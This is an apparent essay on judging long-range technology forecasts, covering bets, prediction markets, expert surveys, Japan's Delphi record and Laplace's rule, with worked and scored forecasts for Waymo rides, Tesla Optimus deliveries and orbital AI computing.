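Long-term bets are a rarer kind of evidence. In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds, with both sides staking the same amount, that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Anyone who thought the chance was below 50% had a reason to accept, and so many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets.

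Paul Christiano's own probability was 60% in April 2016, so he expected to gain about 20 cents for each dollar staked. He lowered it to 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He conceded in July 2023, writing on the forum LessWrong that only Phoenix clearly had a service that met the terms (Christiano 2023). A reader pointed out that Cruise was operating or planning to operate in several other cities, but riders in San Francisco, for instance, still had to join a waiting list.

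The dozen losses amount to one wrong forecast, because all the bets depended on nearly the same event. Looking back, Christiano thought 30–40% would have been a better estimate in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The outcome can't confirm this, because the lowest forecast always scores best when a single event fails to happen. Here the penalty is 0.36 for a forecast of 60%, about 0.12 for 35% and 0.01 for 10%.

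He drew several lessons:

- The gap between "pretty good" and good enough to deploy is much larger than results on academic tests suggest.
- Experts' doubts can reflect real obstacles that they find hard to explain. Christiano had spent only 10–20 hours learning about the field.
- Driving depends unusually heavily on never making a bad mistake in a rare situation, so its delays may not be typical of other jobs.

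The bet also suggests that not everyone in the industry was too optimistic. The three people Christiano consulted who worked on self-driving cars thought even 50% was crazy, at a time when executives were promising the cars within about five years. When engineers and executives disagree this much, the engineers' view deserves more weight, because they know the obstacles and gain less from announcing a date.

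Waymo met the ten-city condition by itself in 2026, growing from five cities at the start of the year to 13 or 14 metropolitan areas by 1 September. This was roughly two and a half to three years late. The exact date depends on whether services open only to selected riders count. In a comment under his 2023 essay, Christiano had given a new median of two and a half years for a self-driving service that the public could hail in ten of the 50 largest US cities. That median fell in early 2026 and was off by months.

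### Prediction markets

A prediction market turns bets like these into a price. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so the market rewards people for bringing new information.

Prediction market prices are less reliable for distant events. If savings earn 4% a year, $1 in ten years is worth 68 cents now, so even a contract on an event that is sure to happen should trade at about 68 cents unless the exchange pays interest. Very unlikely events can be overpriced for a similar reason. A trader who is sure that a 5-cent contract will pay nothing can take the other side for 95 cents, but that earns only 5% in total over ten years. Few people will bother, so the price may stay at 5 cents even if the real chance is close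 to zero.

Forecasters should also check how much money is at stake in a market. If there is little trading, one enthusiast, or an investor who wants a company to look promising, can move the price cheaply. For someone planning for the 2030s, a market on the next regulatory decision can be more useful than one on the distant outcome, as long as the decision affects that outcome.

### Surveys of experts

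Survey researchers ask many experts the same question and usually report the median. Respondents rarely gain or lose anything by their answers, so they have little reason to promote a product, but also little incentive to think carefully. The people who reply may also be unusually enthusiastic about the field.

*Driverless Futures* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) found clear signs of this enthusiasm. Its survey, conducted around the turn of 2022, covered 80 people, 37 of whom were developing self-driving technology. The researchers invited 48 directly and recruited 32 through Reddit forums. Almost 90% were men, and their average optimism about technology was close to that of the most optimistic tenth of men in surveys of the British and American public.

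The survey measured attitudes, so it can't be scored as a forecast. The item closest to a forecast was a statement that questions such as what to do after a collision were "teething problems" that would soon be resolved. Of the experts, 46% agreed and 34% disagreed, but the statement gave no date. The answers are more useful for spotting obstacles. Only 46% of the experts thought a self-driving car must be clearly identifiable to other road users, compared with 86% of the British public and 78% of the American public. A forecaster who listened only to the experts could miss a rule that voters might demand.

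An expert also has to know the subject of the forecast. The University of Chicago's Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets asked leading economists whether self-driving cars would do as much for average welfare over the next decade as smartphones had over the last. The Nobel laureate Richard Thaler replied, "I am confident that I have no idea", and added that it wasn't an economics question.

In surveys, AI researchers have given dates and probabilities for physical tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) draws on surveys from 2016 and 2019, and the table gives its figures for four tasks.

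| Task | Median chance within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Middle half of answers for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5% | 50% | 80% | 10–60% |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | 5% | 50% | 90% | 25–80% |
| Assemble Lego | 10% | 30% | 60% | 5–60% |
| Autonomous vehicles "drive best" | 1% | 20% | 70% | 8–40% |

Only 17 to 25 people answered each question, and their answers varied widely. For laundry within five years, answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 50%. Reporting only the median would hide that some respondents considered the event impossible and others considered it certain.

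Katja Grace and colleagues set stricter conditions when they surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. A robot had to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical worker in a clothes shop. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 5.6 years, or by about early 2022. That was too early. By 2024 robots could fold clothes in demonstrations, but much more slowly than a shop worker. The folding robot in one of the autumn 2026 studies still failed about one time in six after training on human demonstrations.

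The researchers were too cautious about running. They gave even odds that a two-legged robot would beat the fastest people over 5 kilometres of city streets within 11.8 years, by 2028. In April 2026 a humanoid from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in a little over 50 minutes, faster than the human world record of about 57. It averaged about 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, and the human road record for that distance is 12 minutes 49 seconds. The robots ran on a separate track, so a strict scorer might want a race on the same street, but a robot has reached the required speed about two years earlier than forecast.

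In a much larger survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues added a question about installing the electrical wiring in a new house. Respondents thought AI would take more than ten years to have an even chance of doing this, so it is too early to score their forecast. The two earlier results fit the wider record of robots, whose legs have improved faster than their hands.

The wording of a question also changes the answers. Grace's team asked some people for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the probability that it would happen by a fixed year. The first group tended to give earlier dates for AI that could do all human tasks. Before comparing two surveys, a forecaster should check that they used the same form of question.

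### Japan's Delphi panels

In a Delphi survey, organisers send a panel of experts the same questionnaire at least twice. After each round they show everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts can revise their own. The method lets panellists learn from one another without deferring to the most famous member.

Japan's government has run such a survey about every five years since 1971, and each one covers the following 30 years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that the number of topics grew from 644 in the first survey to 1,149 in the fifth. Each topic describes a development, such as a network for booking travel worldwide, and the date published for it is the median of the experts' answers.

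Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the experts' opinions moved closer together in the second round, especially about dates. For around 20% of topics, the expected date moved two or three years later. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because some people may simply join the majority.

Expert panels later judged how many topics had come true. The table gives results about 20 years after each survey, from *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所.

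| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the 70% or so success rate often quoted for this record comes from topics that were only partly realised. The share of topics that came fully true fell from 28% to 10%. One likely reason is that later surveys included more topics about a technology's widespread use. Such use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often marked these topics as partly realised. 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reviewed 1,596 topics from the 1990s surveys and again found that about 70% were fully or partly realised.

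The experts may have got the date wrong even for the fully realised topics. The assessors didn't compare predicted and actual years, because they often couldn't tell exactly when something had come true. A topic that experts expected in 1999 but that arrived in 2008 still counted as a success in 2009.

Yokoo also found that the rate varied by field, with a high share of topics fully realised in information technology and poor results in transport and energy. Cost was a major obstacle in transport and space, alongside technical problems. Road traffic management systems appeared from the first survey onwards, and the experts kept predicting later dates for them. The overall rate of 70% is therefore probably too high for forecasts about vehicles and spacecraft.

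横尾 (2010), in *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, the Japanese version of the same research, found that 20–30% of the topics experts had expected to be realised only after the assessment date were already at least partly realised. In the 1992 survey, this was true of 29 of 46 such topics in the life sciences, but of only one or two each in energy and space. The method is especially poor at predicting breakthroughs, because a median hides the views of the few experts who see one coming. Just before scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, the panel had forecast practical cloning of livestock from body cells for 2015.

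### Why these success rates beat the companies'

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported an even higher figure for military forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76, and forecasts about sensing, communications and computing scored higher (0.87) than those about weapons, protection and vehicles (0.65).

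Kott and Perconti marked leniently, counting a statement as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. They chose this rule because armies often don't buy a technology until they need it, which makes sense for planning research. They also left out vague statements and removed the original caveats, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". Removing caveats makes forecasts more likely to fail, but they didn't penalize forecasters for missing important technologies.

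Suppose an executive promised in 2016 that their company would have driverless taxis on the road by 2021, and the company then closed its programme without launching any. The promise failed, but it would still be true under Kott and Perconti's rule, because Waymo had opened a small driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

Kott and Perconti describe a much stricter test, used in a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues. A forecast succeeded only if the event missed the forecast year by no more than 30% of the time between making the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 2010 for 2020 would succeed only if the event came between 2017 and 2023. Even Christiano's seven-year bet, read as a forecast for July 2023, would fail this test, since the window closed in August 2025.

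| Record | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Executives around 2017, in Brooks's table | The promised event, by its date | 0 of 18 |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | The event, close to its date | 14% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | The event, close to its date | 38–39% |
| Japan's first five surveys | At least part of the event, about 20 years later | 64–84% |
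| Kott and Perconti | A tested or experimental system anywhere, with partial marks | 76% |

Much of the spread in these rates could come from differences in the rules for judging forecasts rather than in the forecasters' ability. Company dates are the hardest to meet, because they name one organisation, usually promise a working product and allow only a few years. A starting estimate of 65–75% is reasonable for a claim that somebody will have built a working example within 20 years, but far too high for a claim that a named company will have thousands of machines in use by a given date.

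One forecast on Kott and Perconti's list was that a robotic ground vehicle would be used as a scout. Seven of the nine scientists who assessed it gave it full marks, even though the US Army had fallen far short of Congress's target for unmanned ground vehicles.

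## Putting a forecast together and scoring it

A forecaster can't combine a record such as "none out of eighteen" with other evidence until it becomes a probability. The raw success rate is 0%, which would mean that no executive's date for driverless cars could ever come true. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids such certainty:

Probability of success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

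For the eighteen promises in Brooks's table, this gives 1/20, or 5%. Laplace assumed that, before anyone sees a case, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A success rate of p would produce eighteen failures in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁸, so low rates fit the record far better than high ones. Averaging all the rates, each weighted by that probability, gives 1/20. In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases, which changes the estimate much more when the record is short than when it is long.

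### Why 5% is misleading

Brooks published the table to remind readers "how strong the hype was", so he deliberately chose bold promises for it. It is a fair guide to the next bold promise but a poor guide to a modest date, such as the one Waymo gave for opening in Austin.

Some lists are much more selective. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* contains only failed predictions, 44 statements made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. It can show how predictions fail but not how often, because it would contain the same 44 statements if another 400 predictions had come true. The real success rate would then be 90%, but Laplace's rule applied to the list would still give 1/46, or 2%.

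Such lists also record more errors by optimists than by sceptics, because someone who promises a robotaxi by 2020 sets a deadline that can be missed, while someone who expects none before 2032 does not. Only two of Keenable's 44 statements were too pessimistic, and they don't include Brooks's robotaxi date, which was about eight years too late.

The rule also treats the eighteen promises as separate pieces of evidence, although one shared mistake probably caused many of them to fail. It gives 1/5, or 20%, if they amount to only three independent cases, and 33% if they amount to one. With so little evidence, these higher figures mostly reflect Laplace's starting assumption that every success rate was equally likely, which is much too generous for a claim such as a million robotaxis within two years.

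Finally, 5% is the chance that a promise comes true by its own date, which is often not what a forecaster wants to know. Some of what companies promised arrived late.

### Recording the delay

Keenable's list includes Elon Musk's promise of a million robotaxis in 2020 and Tesla's promise of an unsupervised service in Austin in June 2025. The million robotaxis are six years overdue, and Tesla has about 2,000 cars. The Austin service arrived seven months late. Keenable argues that a later arrival doesn't make the original deadline correct, which is the right way to score the person who set it. But recording both promises as "missed" loses information that would help forecast the next launch.

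Tesla planned to offer rides in six more cities by the end of 2025 but opened in none of them on time. Laplace's rule therefore gives a (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 12.5%, chance that the next such city will open by its date. Three of the six had driverless rides within seven months of the deadline, so allowing a seven-month delay raises the chance to (3 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 50%. Both figures are rough because the six cities depended on the same software and managers.

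The other three cities have still not opened, 11 months after the deadline. A forecaster should record their delays as "more than 11 months" rather than leave them out until they open. Averaging only the cities that have opened would put Tesla's typical delay at about half a year, which is too low because the longest delays are the last to end.

### A million Waymo rides in a week

The next three forecasts run to 31 December 2027. None of the events had happened by early December 2026.

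> Will Waymo give at least 1 million paid rides in a single week ending on or before 31 December 2027? The cars must have nobody in the driver's seat. Rides booked through Uber count. Waymo or Alphabet must publish the figure by 31 March 2028. A monthly or quarterly total that averages at least a million a week also counts.

Recent growth is a better starting point here than a list of promises. Waymo was probably giving between 550,000 and 650,000 rides a week nationwide in September 2026, and its rides in California had grown by 50% in a year. Fifteen more months at that rate would multiply the total by 1.5^1.25, or 1.66, to between 910,000 and 1.08 million rides a week. Based on growth alone, the chance is a little over half.

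Waymo's plans to expand its fleet raise the forecast. About 4,000 cars were each giving roughly 150 rides per week, and the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If it gets only half that many, and each car gives a third fewer rides because the new cities are quieter, the fleet would still give a million rides per week (10,000 × 100).

The drop in Waymo's California rides in the summer of 2026 is a reason for caution. Hubbard calculated that they averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, before rising by 24% in September. A longer pause, or an accident like the one that ended Cruise's service, could use up most of the fifteen months. Waymo might also pass a million without publishing a figure, though it would have good reason to announce such a round number. A reasonable final forecast is 75%, with a range of 65–85%.

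Earlier crowd forecasts were more optimistic. In February 2026, Manifold's play-money market *How many Waymo rides per week at end of 2026?* gave only a 26% chance that Waymo would be providing fewer than a million rides a week at the end of the year. In June, the price on Kalshi, a real-money exchange, implied an 85% chance that Waymo would officially announce a million paid rides a week before 2027, according to ClearMarket's *Will Waymo announce 1 million paid rides per week*. Both forecasts will almost certainly be wrong. Traders may have relied on Waymo's own target for the end of 2026.

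Traders had also put only about $4,800 into that Kalshi contract. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* considers Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets, which averaged $8,000, too small for their prices to be credible. A forecaster shouldn't use an 85% price for 2026 to justify an even higher figure for 2027, because the traders misjudged the first year.

### A thousand Optimus robots for outside customers

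> Will Tesla deliver at least 1,000 Optimus robots to outside customers by 31 December 2027? A robot counts as delivered when it reaches the customer's own site. Sales, leases and paid trials all count, but robots that go to SpaceX or any other company Elon Musk runs do not. The answer will be based on the figure Tesla publishes by 31 March 2028. If Tesla publishes no figure by then, the answer is no.

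The rule about SpaceX could matter because, without it, Tesla could meet the threshold by sending 1,000 robots to a company with the same chief executive. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on 3 December that talks with SpaceX were progressing, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Small differences in wording have cost people money. Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service on 22 June 2025. Eight days later, bets on the site Polymarket that it would launch one by the end of June were about to lose, because a service open only to invited riders didn't count. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week*, put the money staked at $7.2 million.

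Tesla and Musk gave five dates for Optimus before 2026, covering production, factory work and supplies to other companies, and missed them all. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 1/7, or 14%, chance of meeting the next date. The two dates they have met since then were for starting a production line, which is easier than supplying a machine that customers can use.

The 14% is the chance of an easier event, that the first outside deliveries happen on time. Musk expects those around the end of 2027, so 1,000 by then would beat his forecast. If the first robots go out on time, there might be a one-in-five chance that 1,000 follow before the new year. The overall probability is then 0.14 × 0.2, or about 3%.

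At several hundred robots a week, Tesla could make 1,000 in a few weeks, so production is not the main obstacle. But Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla wants the first 10,000 to 20,000 for its own training programme and plans to change the robot's main chip around April 2027. Few companies would want robots that Tesla was about to replace. Lambert also described breaking hands and suppliers that couldn't keep up. However, one friendly customer could take 1,000 robots on a cheap lease. The final forecast is 3%, with a range of 1–6%.

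### A megawatt of AI computing in orbit

> Will AI computers in Earth orbit draw a total of at least 1 megawatt at the same time, for at least 24 hours, on or before 31 December 2027? The total includes all operators' satellites and counts the power drawn by chips and the servers around them, not the capacity of solar panels. The question resolves based on figures that operators publish by 31 March 2028.

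The AI satellites now in orbit probably draw a few kilowatts in total. Google and Starcloud have kept one of the three launch dates whose outcomes are known, so Laplace's rule gives a 2/5, or 40%, chance that the next one is kept. But each of those dates was for one small craft. None of the six large constellations in the space record kept its original date, although Starlink came close, so the same rule gives 1/8, or 12.5%. That is a starting estimate of the chance that SpaceX launches its first AI1 computing satellite on time in late 2027. Reaching a megawatt would take nine of these satellites at their average power of 120 kilowatts.

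Suppose a forecaster splits the AI1 route into three steps and judges each one separately:

1. SpaceX finishes nine full-power satellites by mid-December 2027 (6.2%).
2. A rocket is free to launch them before the end of the year (44.5%).
3. All nine unfold, stay cool and run at full load in time (26%).

Multiplying these gives 0.062 × 0.445 × 0.26, or 0.7%. This is too low because the steps are linked. If SpaceX has finished nine satellites by December, its engineering has probably gone well, which makes the other two steps more likely. To see how much this matters, suppose the whole programme has a 15% chance of running on schedule and an 85% chance of running late.

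| Step | If on schedule | If late | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine satellites finished | 30% | 2% | 6.2% |
| Rocket free in time | 70% | 40% | 44.5% |
| All nine at full load | 60% | 20% | 26% |
| All three steps | 12.6% | 0.16% | 2.0% |

The last row multiplies the steps within each column and then takes a weighted average of the two results: 0.15 × 12.6% + 0.85 × 0.16% = 2.0%. This is nearly three times the first answer, although the overall probability of each step is the same. The forecaster's mistake was to multiply probabilities that ignored the earlier steps. If nine satellites exist, the chance of a free rocket is 62%, not 44.5%, and if they also reach orbit, the chance that they all work is 53%, not 26%. Multiplying 6.2%, 62% and 53% also gives 2.0%.

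Splitting a forecast into more steps makes this error worse. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a combined chance of only 35%, and many people would hesitate to give any single step more than 90%. If the steps nearly always succeed or fail together, the correct combined chance could be close to 90%.

AI1 is also not the only route. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company would first test computing hardware on its Starlink satellites (胡, 2026, *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了*). If each satellite carried 5 kilowatts of AI chips, 200 of them would make a megawatt. Starship released 26 Starlink satellites on its first orbital flight, so launching 200 at that rate would take eight flights. NVIDIA's new space computer could also go into other companies' spacecraft (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*), and Chinese builders have their own plans.

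Suppose the Starlink route has a 2% chance and all the others together have 1%. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be:

1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 4.9%

Links between routes lower the overall chance of success, unlike links between steps, which raise it. If the AI1 route fails because Starship has stopped flying, the Starlink route probably fails too, so the chance that at least one route succeeds is below 4.9%. It can't be below 2%, the chance of the most likely route alone. The final forecast is 4%, with a range of 2–8% to allow for errors in all these judgements.

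In March 2026, a market listed beside Manifold's *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?* gave Starcloud (formerly Lumen Orbit) a 2% chance of having a megawatt-scale data centre working in space by the end of 2027. That market covers only one company, and its price was nine months old by December, so it is compatible with a 4% chance that anyone will have one by then. Another market listed there gave a 5% chance that at least 1% of the world's data-centre capacity would be in space by the end of 2028. That would take thousands of AI1 satellites, so 5% looks much too high.

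Polymarket has a similar question with a lower threshold. According to Struct, it requires a spacecraft with at least 100 data-centre chips to reach orbit by the end of 2027. A hundred H100s would draw at most about 70 kilowatts, so the question could resolve yes with far less than a megawatt in orbit. A single AI1 might not qualify, because NVIDIA's computer for SpaceX has only 72 AI chips. Only 22 traders had bet on the question, staking $569 in all.

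### When to change the number

News should change a forecast only if it was more likely in one outcome than in the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the news if the event will happen ÷ chance of the news if it won't)

Odds are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a 4% chance of a megawatt running in orbit by December becomes 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or 0.042. Suppose SpaceX launches its first full-power AI1 by 30 June 2027, months ahead of its plan. Such an early launch might have a 40% chance if a megawatt will be running by December, and a 3% chance if it won't. The first figure is well short of 100% because the megawatt could come from a rush of launches later in the year or from Starlink satellites. The ratio is 40 ÷ 3, or 13.3, so the new odds are 0.042 × 13.3, or 0.56, which is a probability of 36%.

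If June ends without a launch, the ratio is 60 ÷ 97, or 0.62, and the forecast falls from 4% to 2.5%. The fall is small because SpaceX never planned to launch that early. A forecaster who raises the forecast after good news but doesn't lower it when good news fails to arrive will gradually become too optimistic.

The table gives illustrative ratios for other news about the three forecasts.

| News | Forecast it affects | Ratio | Change |
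|---|---|---|---|
| US regulators approve SpaceX's computing satellites | A megawatt in orbit | 1.1 | 4% to 4.4% |
| Tesla reports building 2,000 Optimus robots a week in June 2027 | 1,000 robots delivered | 2 | 3% to 6% |
| Waymo stops all its services for three months in 2027 | A million rides in a week | 1/6 | 75% to 33% |

The first of these has already happened. The US Federal Communications Commission approved the satellites on 25 November 2026, and the 4% already includes the effect of that approval. It justified only a small change to the forecast because approval was likely whether or not SpaceX was on schedule. The permit's deadlines are also loose, as 胡 reported that SpaceX doesn't have to start launching until November 2033. A permit should change a forecast much more when getting it is the main obstacle, as it was for Waymo in San Diego.

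Faster robot production at Tesla would be only moderate evidence, because Tesla could keep all the robots for training. A Waymo recall should hardly change the forecast if the company could fix the fault with a software update within days, but if regulators ordered the cars off the road, the change could be as large as in the table.

A repeated promise is no reason to change a forecast. On 3 December, Musk told shareholders to expect useful Optimus robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. He had given nearly the same date in October, and he would probably have repeated it whether or not the robot's hands were close to ready.

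Time passing is also evidence, so a forecast for two weeks ahead should usually be more confident than one for two months ahead, even if nothing surprising has happened. On 31 October 2025, Manifold's *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2025?* gave a 59% chance to the range from 400,000 to 800,000. By 15 December the chance was 91%, which means the odds had risen by a factor of seven, from 1.4 to 10. Some of that rise could have come from news about Waymo.

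### Scoring a sceptic and an enthusiast

The next table applies the Brier score to eight questions with known answers. The forecasters and their probabilities are invented. In this example, they answered the questions about 2025 early that year and the rest in January 2026.

| Question | Outcome | Sceptic | Penalty | Enthusiast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo opens in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
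| Tesla sells rides in Austin with no employee aboard by June 2025 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Tesla builds 2,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Tesla has driverless rides in at least one of six more cities by the end of 2025 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Waymo opens in all five cities it promised for 2026 | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Tesla sells rides in the Cybercab by the end of 2026 | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 80% | 0.04 |
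| IDC counts over 14,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Waymo announces a million rides a week before November 2026 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.36 |
| **Average** | | | **0.236** | | **0.244** |

The scores are almost equal, and both are only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. The sceptic did very well on Tesla's dates for 2025 but lost nearly all of that advantage on the Cybercab and the humanoids. The enthusiast trusted Tesla's dates for 2025 nearly as much as Waymo's, although only Waymo kept its dates that year.

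Eight questions are too few to show which forecaster is better. If the Cybercab had slipped to January 2027, the sceptic's average score would have been 0.136 and the enthusiast's 0.319, so one product's launch date would have made the sceptic look far better.

Choosing the questions after the outcomes are known can decide who wins. On the four questions that resolved no, the sceptic averages 0.006 and the enthusiast 0.46. On the four that resolved yes, the sceptic averages 0.465 and the enthusiast 0.025. A contest that drew its questions from a list of failed promises, such as Keenable's, would give almost any sceptic a good score.

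Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities would have beaten both of them, and it requires no knowledge of cars or robots. The averaged forecast, which gives 75% for Waymo's first two cities and 45% for Tesla's June launch, for example, scores 0.160. Because the penalty is the square of the error, an averaged forecast can never score worse than the average of the two forecasters' scores, which here is 0.240. The gain is largest when the forecasters disagree strongly and each is right on different questions.

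Market prices can be scored the same way. In June 2026, Kalshi's traders gave Waymo a 9% chance of announcing a million weekly rides before September and a 57% chance of doing so before November. Waymo made no such announcement before either deadline, so the penalties were 0.008 and 0.325. If December also passes without one, the 85% price for an announcement before 2027 will add a penalty of 0.72. The three penalties would then average 0.35, worse than answering 50% each time, but all three forecasts depend on the growth of one company and should count as little more than one mistake.

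The three forecasts that run to the end of 2027 will be just as easy to score. If Waymo reaches a million rides in a week and the other two events don't happen, the average penalty will be 0.02. If none of the three happens, it will be 0.19, almost all of it because the forecast gave Waymo a 75% chance.
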